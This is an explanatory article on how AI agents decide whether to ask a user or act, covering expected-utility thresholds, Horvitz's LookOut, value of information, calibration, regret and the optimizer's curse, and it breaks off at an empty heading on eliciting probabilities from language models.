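# When an AI agent misjudges whether to ask or act: wrong confidence and wrong estimates of user costs

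## The expected-utility rule for asking or acting

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, such as sending email, booking travel or editing files. People's instructions usually leave something out. Suppose a colleague, Bob, emails a user "How about lunch on Thursday?" and the user tells the agent to set it up. Bob wrote late on Wednesday night, so he may well have meant Thursday of next week. If the agent guesses and books the wrong day, the user has to notice, apologise to Bob and rearrange the lunch. If the agent asks which Thursday, the user has to break off from other work to answer, often only to confirm what the agent would have done anyway.

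An ask-or-act policy is a rule that determines, for each request or each step of a task, whether the agent proceeds or first consults the user. The standard policy comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. For each option, the agent assigns every possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how good that outcome is for the user. It multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability and adds the results to get the option's expected utility, then chooses the option with the highest total. The arithmetic is easy, but the probabilities and utilities are hard to estimate. An agent with bad estimates can follow the rule exactly and still ask unnecessary questions or take the wrong action.

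### Two thresholds

Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* worked out the rule for software that offers help unprompted. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can make the next move.) The program uses evidence E, such as the text of an email, to compute the probability p that the user has a goal G, such as putting an appointment in the calendar. It can then act (A), open a dialogue (D) or do nothing (¬A). The user either has the goal or does not (¬G), so there are six possible outcomes, each with a utility between 0 and 1. The values in this table are illustrative.

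| | User has the goal | User does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0 |
| Ask | u(D,G) = 0.7 | u(D,¬G) = 0.7 |
| Do nothing | u(¬A,G) = 0.25 | u(¬A,¬G) = 1 |

The expected utilities of the three options are:

Act: p · u(A,G) + (1 − p) · u(A,¬G)

Ask: p · u(D,G) + (1 − p) · u(D,¬G)

Do nothing: p · u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A,¬G)

Each of these is a straight line when plotted against p. With the numbers in the table, acting is worth p, asking is worth 0.7 regardless of p, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.75p. Doing nothing is therefore best when p is below 0.4, asking is best between 0.4 and 0.7, and acting is best above 0.7. *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action* (Horvitz, 2003), a patent on the method, uses the same two thresholds as an example. At a probability of 0.6, the program suggests the appointment and waits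 for approval.

The threshold between dialogue and action matters most for an agent that already has a request in hand. To find it for any utilities, set the first two expressions equal and collect terms:

p · [u(A,G) − u(D,G)] = (1 − p) · [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

Solving for p gives

p* = [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)])

The numerator is the utility gained by asking when the guess is wrong. The other term in the denominator is the utility lost by asking when the guess is right. The larger the gain is relative to the loss, the surer the agent has to be before it acts alone. The second and third expressions give the threshold between doing nothing and dialogue in the same way.

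Two thresholds exist only if the expected utility of asking is high enough. In the table, the lines for acting and for doing nothing cross at p = 0.57, where both are worth about 0.57. If the user were in the middle of a presentation and a question were worth only 0.5, asking would never be the best option, and a single threshold would separate doing nothing from acting. Horvitz also notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers it.

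*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the same algebra to robots that take spoken-style instructions through a language model. For example, "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous if the robot's workspace stocks three types of bolt. Derner assigns a loss of 1 to asking a needless question, 5 to carrying out an ambiguous instruction, and 20 to carrying out an unsafe one. If the only alternative to "clear" is "ambiguous", the robot should go ahead when the probability of "clear" exceeds 5/6, about 83%. If the only alternative is "unsafe", the threshold is 18/19, about 95%. Derner presents these losses as an operator's preferences and does not claim to have measured them.

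### The simple case: 20 minutes against 2

When a user has given an explicit request, doing nothing is seldom a serious option, and the rule shrinks to a comparison of two costs. Let p be the agent's confidence, meaning its probability that the intended action is what the user wants and will succeed. Let L be the loss from a wrong action, including the time to find and undo it. Let K be the cost of a question, including interruption, the effort of answering and delay. A right action costs nothing, and a question always leads to the right action. Then acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L and asking costs K. The agent should act if

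(1 − p)L < K, or equivalently p > 1 − K/L

The longer formula gives the same result with u(A,G) = 0, u(A,¬G) = −L and both dialogue utilities at −K.

If a wrong booking takes 20 minutes of the user's time and a question takes 2, the agent should act only when its confidence is above 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. At a confidence of 0.8, the expected loss from acting is 4 minutes, so the agent should ask. At 0.95, the expected loss is 1 minute, so the agent should act, even though one in twenty such bookings will be wrong. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so they could also be measured in seconds or dollars. If a question takes as much time as a mistake, the threshold falls to zero and the agent should never ask.

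*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) considers an agent that either implements its own decision or hands it to a human. It proves that the only confidence threshold that minimises expected cost is 1 − K/L, where K is the cost of a hand-over and L is the cost of an error. If an error is four times as costly as a hand-over, the agent should implement its decision when it is at least 75% confident. The proof assumes that the agent's probabilities are accurate, and a second theorem shows that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost.

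This formula makes several other assumptions, including that the agent gets only one chance. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and lets the user correct the agent after it has acted, which in effect makes L smaller. If the lunch with Bob appears on screen as a draft and the user can fix the day in 3 minutes, the threshold drops from 0.9 to about 0.33, and the agent should usually just make the draft. If the agent has already emailed Bob, L stays at 20 minutes. L therefore depends on the action and its circumstances, and an agent that uses one value for every action will often have the wrong threshold.

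### LookOut

Horvitz developed the two-threshold rule with LookOut, a program that ran on top of Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to look at the calendar or schedule something. If the probability was below the lower threshold, LookOut did nothing. If it was between the two thresholds, LookOut asked the user, in some settings through an animated character with a synthetic voice. If it was above the upper threshold, LookOut parsed the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save.

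A text classifier supplied the probability. It was a support vector machine, a statistical method that learns from labelled examples to sort items into two classes. Horvitz first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. The program then kept collecting examples by recording whether the user went to the calendar soon after reading a message. Horvitz's patent adds clues from outside the message body, such as who received it, since an email addressed only to the user is more likely to lead to an appointment than one sent to a large group.

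The utilities had no such source. LookOut came with default values, which users could replace, or they could skip utilities and set the two thresholds by hand. In the patent's example, a user who dislikes unwanted actions sets the upper threshold at 90%, and one who has come to trust the program sets it at 70%. Horvitz points out that choosing a threshold also implicitly chooses utilities. Under the simple rule, a 90% threshold implies that a mistake is ten times as bad as a question, and a 70% threshold implies that it is a little over three times as bad. Probably few users would recognise those ratios as their own opinion.

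Rough numbers were tolerable in LookOut because its mistakes did little harm. A user could close a wrongly opened calendar window in a moment, and an unanswered question timed out by itself. If the program could not identify a specific day, it displayed the whole week and left the rest to the user, which Horvitz describes as doing less but doing it correctly. He was more careful about when to interrupt. He measured how long people spent on a message before they turned to the calendar, found that the time rose with the message's length, and had LookOut delay its offer accordingly.

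### Choosing among several questions

LookOut essentially had one question to ask, which was whether the user wanted its help. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book a flight to London, which leaves open the budget, the departure time and the user's patience with layovers. The agent has to choose what to ask about as well as whether to ask.

The general rule scores each question by its value of information: the expected improvement in the final decision from learning the answer, before subtracting the question's cost. Write θ for one version of what the user might want, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) for the utility of action a if θ is the truth. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

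V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

Now take a question q with possible answers y. Each answer would change the probabilities from b to some new set b_y, and the agent would then pick the best action for those. Averaging over the answers, according to how likely each one is, gives

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b)

For each candidate question, the agent subtracts the cost K of asking from the expected gain in utility. It asks the question with the highest net value if that value is above zero. It repeats these steps after each answer and acts once no question has a positive net value.

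For a single uncertain action and an answer that fully resolves the uncertainty, this reduces to the simple rule. Acting now is worth −(1 − p)L and acting after the answer is worth 0, so the question is worth (1 − p)L, and the agent should ask when that exceeds K.

Suppose each question takes 2 minutes of the user's time. The agent is 80% sure of the travel date, and a ticket for the wrong day would take the user 20 minutes to exchange. Asking about the date saves an expected 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes, which is more than the question takes. The agent is only 50% sure whether the user prefers a window or an aisle seat, but changing a seat takes one minute, so asking saves an expected half a minute. The agent should therefore ask about the date and pick the seat itself, although it is much less certain about the seat. A policy that asks wherever uncertainty is greatest would wrongly ask about the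 seat instead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make the same objection to methods that choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), which presents a test of how well agents question people, similarly defines a good agent as one that finds the few missing facts that would change its decision.

Because the formula values one question at a time, it can miss pairs of questions whose answers are useless separately but decisive together. Both questions score zero, so the agent asks neither. The formula also needs far more input than the simple rule: a list of everything the user might want, a probability for each item, a utility for each pairing of wish and action, and a forecast of the user's answers. Dong and colleagues use a language model to produce the probabilities and forecasts, and how well such versions perform is an empirical question.

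### Calibration and discrimination

Both forms of the rule treat the probabilities they are given as accurate. LookOut got its probabilities from a classifier. An agent built on a language model can use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, or it can prompt the model to state a probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that one of these can be accurate while the other is not.

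Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, a system makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, and calibration means that about 80 of them turn out right. Formally, for every value of p,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Expected calibration error (ECE), a measure from Naeini and colleagues, summarizes in one number how far an agent's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, we sort the cases into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. For example, an agent might handle 100 requests, with a confidence of 0.95 on 60 of them and 0.70 on the other 40. If it is right on 48 of the first group (80%) and 28 of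 the second (70%), the gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

With the action threshold at 0.9, this seemingly modest error would lead the agent to act on exactly the 60 requests where its confidence is inflated. The true rate for those requests is 80%, so it should have asked about every one. If the same gap had been between 0.55 and 0.70, it would have changed no decisions. ECE doesn't capture this difference because it averages over the whole range of confidence, while the rule depends only on which side of the threshold each case falls. ECE also changes with the choice of bins, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note.

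They also give a case in which calibration alone is of little use. A model that always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But an agent with that confidence and a threshold of 0.9 for acting would ask about every request, including the 70% it would have gotten right.

What this agent lacks is discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates the cases that succeed from the cases that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong prediction at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. In symbols, with C⁺ for the confidence of a right answer and C⁻ for that of a wrong one, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives

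AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ · P(C⁺ = C⁻)

Suppose an agent takes three right actions with confidences of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60, and two wrong ones with 0.70 and 0.50. Pairing each right action with each wrong one gives six pairs. The right action has the higher confidence in all but one (0.60 against 0.70), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1. The model that always reports 0.7 ties every pair and scores 0.5, the same as chance.

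AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving all five figures leaves it at 0.83, but the agent's highest confidence is then below 0.5, so it asks every time. This is comparatively easy to fix, because doubling the figures restores the old decisions. No such formula helps the model that always reports 0.7, because it gives every request the same confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate to 5% also discards 52% of the right answers. An agent that asks instead of withholding would ask a needless question in each of those cases.

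### The inputs that can be wrong

In a 2007 essay Horvitz, in *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, wrote that assistants may often face inescapable uncertainty about people's goals, about the accuracy of their own solutions and about whether a given moment is a good one to intervene. In terms of the rule, the following can be off:

- The confidence p. It can be too high or too low overall, or it can fail to tell good guesses from bad ones. It can also rest on an incomplete list of readings: an agent that has never considered next Thursday will be nearly certain of this one.

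- The loss L. If the lunch booking takes 5 minutes to put right instead of 20, the threshold should be 0.6. If nobody notices until Bob is sitting alone in the restaurant and the repair takes an hour, it should be about 0.97.

- The cost K. A question that breaks the user's concentration and really costs 10 minutes brings the threshold down to 0.5. Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues (2003), in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, treated this cost as something to infer. Their notification system estimated from the calendar, room sound and head position how absorbed the user was, and set the cost of interrupting accordingly, though the cost attached to each state still came from preferences that users adjusted with sliders.

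- Availability, the probability that the user can answer within a given period. The simple rule puts it at 1. The same notification system estimated the chance that an alert would reach the user at all.

- The answer. The simple rule assumes that the user understands the question, knows what they want and replies correctly.

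## How a wrong estimate becomes a wrong decision

An error in the agent's confidence does harm only when it puts a request on the wrong side of the action threshold. In the lunch example, where a mistake takes 20 minutes of the user's time and a question takes 2, the threshold is 0.9. Suppose the agent states a confidence of 0.99 for a group of requests and is right on only 91% of them. It is overconfident by 8 points, but this does no harm, because an agent that knew the true figure would also have acted. If it states 0.91 and is right on 89%, the error is only 2 points, but the agent acts when it should have asked.

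### The regret formula

The regret of a decision is its expected loss minus that of the best available decision. Calculating it requires the calibration curve r(p), the share of requests the agent gets right when it states confidence p. A calibrated agent has r(p) = p for every p.

For requests with stated confidence p, acting really costs (1 − r(p))L on average and asking costs K. Writing t* for the action threshold 1 − K/L, the difference is

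(1 − r(p))L − K = L · (t* − r(p))

If this is positive, asking is better, and an agent that acts loses that amount. If it is negative, acting is better, and an agent that asks loses the same amount with the sign reversed. So

regret(p) = L · |r(p) − t*| if p and r(p) lie on opposite sides of t*, and 0 otherwise

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* for any choice between two actions with two possible outcomes. In place of L, they use a general utility scale, which is the benefit of the right decision over the wrong one, summed over the two outcomes. Here, asking instead of acting saves L − K when the guess is wrong, and acting instead of asking saves K when it is right, so the sum is L.

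Suppose the agent states a confidence of 0.92 on a kind of request it gets right only 70% of the time. It acts without telling the user, who loses an expected 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, when a question would have taken 2. The regret is 20 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 4 minutes. Now suppose it states 0.85 on requests it gets right 97% of the time. It asks, which takes the user 2 minutes, when acting would have lost an expected 0.6. The regret is 20 × (0.97 − 0.9) = 1.4 minutes.

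A change in the stated confidence affects the regret only if it crosses the threshold. If the true rate is 0.70, stated confidences of 0.92 and 0.999 lead to the same action and the same 4 minutes of regret. The agent's total regret is the regret at each confidence level times the number of requests at that level, summed over all levels. An agent that rarely gets requests near the threshold can therefore be quite badly calibrated and still make good decisions.

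### Silent actions and needless questions

A needless question does the most harm when the agent would certainly have been right. Then r(p) = 1 and the regret is L(1 − t*) = K, so the user loses at most the 2 minutes the question takes. The regret from acting silently is largest when the agent was certain to be wrong, where r(p) = 0 and the regret is L · t* = L − K, or 18 minutes. The user still spends the full 20 minutes fixing a wrongly booked lunch, but regret is measured relative to asking, which would have taken 2 minutes.

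One silent action can therefore do as much harm as nine needless questions. But few requests come near either limit, and the more common mistake can easily do more harm in total. With the regrets calculated above, three needless questions at 1.4 minutes each waste slightly more time than one silent action at 4 minutes. If an agent asks 20 such questions and takes three such actions a day, the user loses 28 minutes to the questions and 12 to the actions, but will probably remember the actions better.

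A needless question can waste more time than wrongly acting without asking if answering the question takes more than half as long as fixing a mistake. Suppose the agent only drafts the booking, and the user can fix a wrong day in 3 minutes. If answering a question takes 2 minutes, acting without asking can waste at most 3 − 2 = 1 minute more than asking, while a needless question can waste 2.

### Different requests with the same confidence

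The curve r(p) is an average, and requests with the same stated confidence can have very different chances of success. Suppose an agent states 0.92 for 100 requests. Sixty are routine, like booking the room the user books every week, and the agent has a 0.99 chance of getting each one right. The other 40 are ambiguous, like Bob's lunch, and the chance is 0.80. The average is 0.914, so the agent is almost perfectly calibrated, and it would act on all 100 requests even after correcting its confidence to 0.914. The expected loss is 60 × 0.01 × 20 = 12 minutes on the routine requests and 40 × 0.2 × 20 = 160 minutes on the ambiguous ones, for a total of 172, compared with 200 if it always asked. An agent that could tell the two kinds apart would act on the 60 and ask about the 40, for an expected loss of 12 + 80 = 92 minutes.

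Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the term grouping loss for the variance of the true chances among cases that share a stated confidence. They split the total regret into two parts:

total regret = calibration regret + grouping regret

Calibration regret is how much the agent would reduce its loss if it knew r(p) for every p. Grouping regret is the extra loss it would still have compared with an agent that knew the true chance for each individual request. An agent that has only its stated confidence to go on provably can't do better than to correct p to r(p) and compare the result with t*. To reduce grouping regret, the agent has to use other information about the request.

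The table also includes a second mix, with 30 routine requests and 70 ambiguous ones. The average chance for this mix is 0.857, which is below the threshold.

| Minutes lost on 100 requests, all stated at 0.92 | 60 routine, 40 ambiguous | 30 routine, 70 ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts the 0.92 | 172 (acts on all) | 286 (acts on all) |
| Agent knows the average chance | 172 (acts on all) | 200 (asks about all) |
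| Agent knows the chance for each request | 92 | 146 |
| Calibration regret | 0 | 86 |
| Grouping regret | 80 | 54 |

In the second mix, recalibration saves 86 minutes because the agent stops acting on the ambiguous requests. It also starts asking about the 30 routine ones, and these needless questions make up the remaining 54 minutes of regret.

The same grouping loss can cause more or less regret, depending on where the true chances lie. If the requests stated at 0.92 had true chances of 0.99 and 0.91, the agent should act on all of them and would lose nothing by confusing them. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore give bounds. For requests with average true chance r, at or above the threshold, and variance V, the grouping regret per request is at least

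L · [V − (1 − r)(r − t*)], or zero if this is negative

and at most

½L · [√(V + (r − t*)²) − (r − t*)]

In the first mix, V is about 0.0087, which gives bounds of 15 and 80 minutes per 100 requests. The example is thus nearly the worst case for that amount of variance. For a given V, both bounds are highest when r equals t*. Grouping regret is therefore most serious for requests whose average chance is close to the threshold, which is also where correcting the average helps least.

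Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this on hate-speech detection, where a platform has to weigh missed hate speech against wrongly flagged posts. They used six pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. Their estimate of calibration regret predicted how much a model's decisions would improve after recalibration (r² = 0.88), while ECE hardly predicted it. They then looked at methods that also use the text, such as fine-tuning the model's last layer. Their estimate of grouping regret explained about half the variation in how much these methods improved decisions beyond recalibration, while the usual measures of accuracy and calibration explained at most a tenth.

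### Errors in K and L

An agent with perfect confidence estimates still makes wrong decisions if its threshold is wrong. If it uses a threshold t and the right one is t*, the regret is L · |r(p) − t*| whenever it acts although r(p) is below t*, or asks although r(p) is above t*. A calibrated agent makes these errors exactly when its confidence is between t and t*.

Suppose an agent assumes that a question takes 2 minutes of the user's time and a mistake takes 20 minutes to repair, so it asks whenever its confidence is below 0.9. If a question really takes 10 minutes, the threshold should be 0.5, and the agent asks needlessly when its confidence is between 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.8, acting would take an expected 4 minutes of repair, so asking takes 6 minutes more. If a question does take 2 minutes but a mistake takes an hour to repair, the threshold should be about 0.97. At a confidence of 0.92,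 the agent acts when it should ask, and the expected repair time is 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 minutes, which is 2.8 minutes more than asking would take.

A mistake about one kind of request, such as lunches with Bob, affects only requests of that kind. A mistake about K moves the threshold for every request, and so does a mistake about L if the agent uses one value for all its actions. The loss also grows faster than the error. For example, suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.9 receives 100 requests, with calibrated confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If K is really 4 minutes, the threshold should be 0.8. The agent asks needlessly about 20 requests and loses an average of 1 minute on each, or 20 minutes in total. If K is really 6 minutes, the threshold should be 0.7, and the agent asks needlessly about 40 requests at an average loss of 2 minutes, or 80 minutes in total. Doubling the error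 in the threshold doubles both the number of wrong decisions and the average loss from each. Small errors in K and L are therefore fairly harmless, unless many requests have confidences between the agent's threshold and the correct one.

Errors can also cancel, so correcting only one of them can make decisions worse. An agent that overestimates K and L by the same factor still has the right threshold. An agent that is overconfident but also overestimates L may ask at the right times. For example, it might state a confidence of 0.95 on requests where its true chance of being right is 0.85, and believe that L is 60 minutes when it is 20. Its threshold is about 0.97, so it correctly asks. If a developer then corrects the estimate of L but not the confidence, the threshold drops to 0.9, the agent acts, and the user loses an average of one minute per request compared with asking.

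### Calibration error and decision loss

ECE can overstate the harm from miscalibration because it counts gaps between predicted and actual probabilities even when they change no decision. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. The ECE is 0.2, which is large. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing, because the correct probabilities would lead to the same choice every day.

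Other people using the same forecasts may lose something. For an action with K = 2 and L = 6, an agent should act only if its confidence is above 0.67. If the 60% were the agent's confidence and the true rate were 80%, it would ask when it should have acted, and lose 0.8 minutes each time. Hu and Wu therefore consider all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. For each one, they calculate how much the payoff would rise if the decision-maker replaced each forecast with the actual frequency. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such rise. It suits an agent whose actions have many different values of L, and so many thresholds. For an agent with one known threshold, the calibration regret at that threshold is more informative.

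A survey by Gopalan and Hu (2025), *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, sets out how far the two measures can diverge:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE

Both limits can be reached, at least approximately. Suppose a forecaster always says 50% and the event happens 55% of the time. The ECE is 0.05. Someone with a threshold at 50% ends up on the wrong side of it every time. They are right in 45% of cases and would be right in 55% with the correct figure, so the CDL is 0.10. Now suppose the forecasts are spread evenly between 5% and 100% and are always 5 points too high. The ECE is again 0.05, but for any threshold only the few forecasts just above it lead to a wrong decision, and the CDL is below 0.003. Decision losses can therefore differ by a factor of almost 40 at the same ECE. An agent that states nearly the same confidence for most of its requests resembles the first forecaster,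 so a modest ECE should be less reassuring for such an agent.

ECE can also jump when the forecasts barely change. In another of Gopalan and Hu's examples, one event never happens, another always does, and the forecaster gives both a 50% chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so their ECE is zero, but they don't distinguish the two events. If the forecaster instead gives 49.9% to the event that never happens and 50.1% to the one that always does, the ECE rises to almost 0.5, even though the forecasts now distinguish the events perfectly. CDL has the same defect, and both measures are hard to estimate from limited data.

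For the simple ask-or-act rule, it is enough in one respect to calibrate the system's confidence in its top answer. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considers a system that either answers, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong, or says "I don't know", at a fixed loss between 0 and 1. This is the ask-or-act rule with K/L as the loss for not answering. The paper shows that the system can correctly predict its average loss for every value of that fixed loss if and only if its confidence in its top answer is calibrated. With calibrated confidence, it also cannot do better by using the threshold for a different value.

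Their result does not apply when the loss depends on how the answer is wrong. An agent might be 92% sure which day the user wants a booking for, and the user could fix a wrong booking in 5 minutes. It might also be 92% sure which Bob the user means, but a mistake would send a confidential message to the wrong person. To decide correctly in both cases, the agent needs accurate probabilities for each wrong reading as well as the right one. Zhao and colleagues note that the data needed to get all these probabilities right can grow exponentially with the number of possible answers.

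### The optimizer's curse

An agent's errors can average zero over all its requests and still be mostly in one direction among the requests it acts on. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for analysts who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high. On average, the chosen option is therefore worth less than its estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased.

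In an example from *The Optimizer's Curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. This expected disappointment is smaller when the true values differ, because the highest estimate is then more likely to belong to the best option, but it declines slowly. With true values one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is still 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, a figure that *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes to an error in the simulation.

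An action threshold selects requests in much the same way. Suppose an agent handles 600 requests, and its true chance of success is 0.94 on half of them and 0.86 on the other half. In each half, the agent's confidence is 0.05 too low on a third, correct on a third, and 0.05 too high on a third.

| True chance | Confidence 5 points too low | Confidence correct | Confidence 5 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
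| 0.94 | 0.89, asks | 0.94, acts | 0.99, acts |
| 0.86 | 0.81, asks | 0.86, asks | 0.91, acts |

Over all 600 requests, the average confidence and the average success rate are both 0.90, so comparing the averages doesn't reveal a problem. But the agent is overconfident on 200 of the 300 requests it acts on and underconfident on none. It expects to lose about 1.1 minutes per action but loses about 1.7. Of the 300 requests it asks about, it is underconfident on 200 and overconfident on none. The total regret is 160 minutes, half from acting on the requests where its stated confidence is 0.91 and half from asking about those where it is 0.89.

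In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) study AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test. For a single decision, they calculate that the system will usually reject a change that lowers performance by one standard deviation of the test's noise, but when it accepts one, the score is too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. The same arithmetic applies to an agent's confidence. If the true chance is 0.85 and the stated confidence scatters around it with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16% of requests pass a threshold of 0.9, and the stated confidence for those requests is nearly 8 percentage points too high on average.

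Hu and Tang also measured the effect in practice. With a test of 16 items, the gains from the first changes that systems accepted were overstated by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that Hu and Tang's model predicted. The more precise estimates from a test of 256 items reduced the overstatement to 0.1 points.

So does calibration in the strict sense. If r(p) equals p at every level of confidence, the requests above any threshold succeed as often as the agent expects. The agent in the table is not calibrated, because its errors average zero for each true chance but the requests it puts at 0.91 all have a true chance of 0.86. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which aims for calibration by moving each estimate toward what the analyst would have expected beforehand, and moving it further when the estimate is noisy.

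Even a calibrated agent can be overconfident in the option it chooses if it searches for the highest estimate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate and calibrated on past data, but the treatment it ranks highest has no effect. The search for the best treatment selects one from a region with little data, where the model's errors are largest. An agent might similarly generate ten readings of a request and consider only the one with the highest confidence. Testing calibration on all ten readings would reveal little about the chosen one, so the test should include only readings the agent would choose.

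### Comparison with always asking and always acting

An agent could also ignore its confidence and always ask or always act. Compared with asking, a right action saves the user 2 minutes and a wrong one loses 18. An agent that uses its confidence therefore does better than one that always asks only if it is right on more than nine in ten of the requests it acts on. It does better than one that always acts only if it would have been right on fewer than nine in ten of the requests it asks about. In general, the threshold for both conditions is 1 − K/L. Developers can check them from records of how the actions turned out and how often users confirmed the agent's first guess when it asked.

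A calibrated agent cannot do worse than always asking or always acting, because it acts only on groups of requests whose success rate is above the threshold and asks about the rest. *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models* (Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg, 2015) makes the same point about medical predictions, which do no harm as long as patients given the same predicted risk have the outcome at that rate.

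A miscalibrated agent can lose more time than one that always asks, even if its confidence gives some indication of which requests are riskier. Suppose an agent states 0.95 confidence for 60 requests and is right on 85% of them, and states 0.70 for 40 requests and is right on 72.5%. It acts on the 60, which loses 180 minutes, and asks about the 40, which takes 80. The total is 260 minutes, when always asking would have taken 200.

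*Calibration of risk prediction models*, by Van Calster and Vickers, investigates when wrong risk estimates lead to wrong clinical decisions. A model estimates a patient's risk of a disease, and the doctor treats the patient if the risk is above a threshold. Van Calster and Vickers compared this approach with two fixed policies, treating everyone and treating no one. They used net benefit, which is the number of sick patients treated minus the number of healthy patients treated multiplied by the odds at the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, the benefit of treating one sick patient offsets the harm of treating four healthy ones. They simulated 500,000 patients for each combination of disease rate and discrimination, then distorted the estimated risks without changing their order, so the AUROC stayed the same.

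Every kind of miscalibration reduced the net benefit, but only some made the model worse than a fixed policy. The table applies these results to an agent, with acting in place of treating and the agent's overall success rate in place of the disease rate.

| Error in the confidence | Threshold above the overall success rate | Threshold below the overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Too high throughout | Can be worse than always asking | No worse than a fixed policy |
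| Too low throughout | No worse than a fixed policy | Can be worse than always acting |
| Too extreme (high figures too high, low figures too low) | Can be worse than always asking | Can be worse than always acting |
| Too close to the average | No worse than a fixed policy | No worse than a fixed policy |

The agent in the last row, whose confidences are too close to its average success rate, cannot do worse than the better fixed policy. If the overall success rate is 80% and the threshold is 0.9, that policy is always asking. Confidences too close to 0.8 can only turn some correct actions into questions, so each decision is either the best one or the one that always asking would have produced. A cautious developer who is unsure of an agent's confidence could therefore shrink the figures toward the agent's average success rate.

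Van Calster and Vickers also found that miscalibration did less damage when discrimination was better and when the threshold was close to the overall rate. One of their real cases is a model that predicted whether lymph nodes were benign after chemotherapy for testicular cancer. Surgery would not benefit patients whose nodes were benign. They developed the model on 150 patients from Norway, 52% of whom had benign tissue, and tested it on 315 from Indiana, 27% of whom did. The AUROC was still 0.77, but the estimates were too extreme for the new patients. At thresholds up to 0.15, the model did worse than classifying everyone as benign, and between 0.65 and 0.90 it did worse than classifying no one as benign. Recalibrating it removed the harm in both ranges. An agent could cause similar harm if its developers tune its confidence on one group of users and then offer it to another.

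When mistakes are serious, the threshold is high and will often be above the agent's overall success rate. Overconfidence is then the dangerous error, and the agent's choices should be compared with always asking. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) made a similar comparison by offering language models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose tasks that each model had an even chance of completing, so accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were close to rational given their own estimates of success, but the estimates were too high. GPT-4.1, which stayed overconfident throughout, also earned approximately nothing.

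## How well language models estimate their own chance of success

Language models estimate their own chance of success much more accurately on some tasks than on others. On short multiple-choice questions, the best models judge their own answers about as well as a human tester does. On programming tasks that take up to 15 minutes, three leading models estimated an average chance of 61% to 77% that their finished work had succeeded, but they succeeded on only 22% to 35% of the tasks. Accuracy also depends on how a developer gets the probability from the model, because different methods measure different things.

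### Getting a probability out of a model

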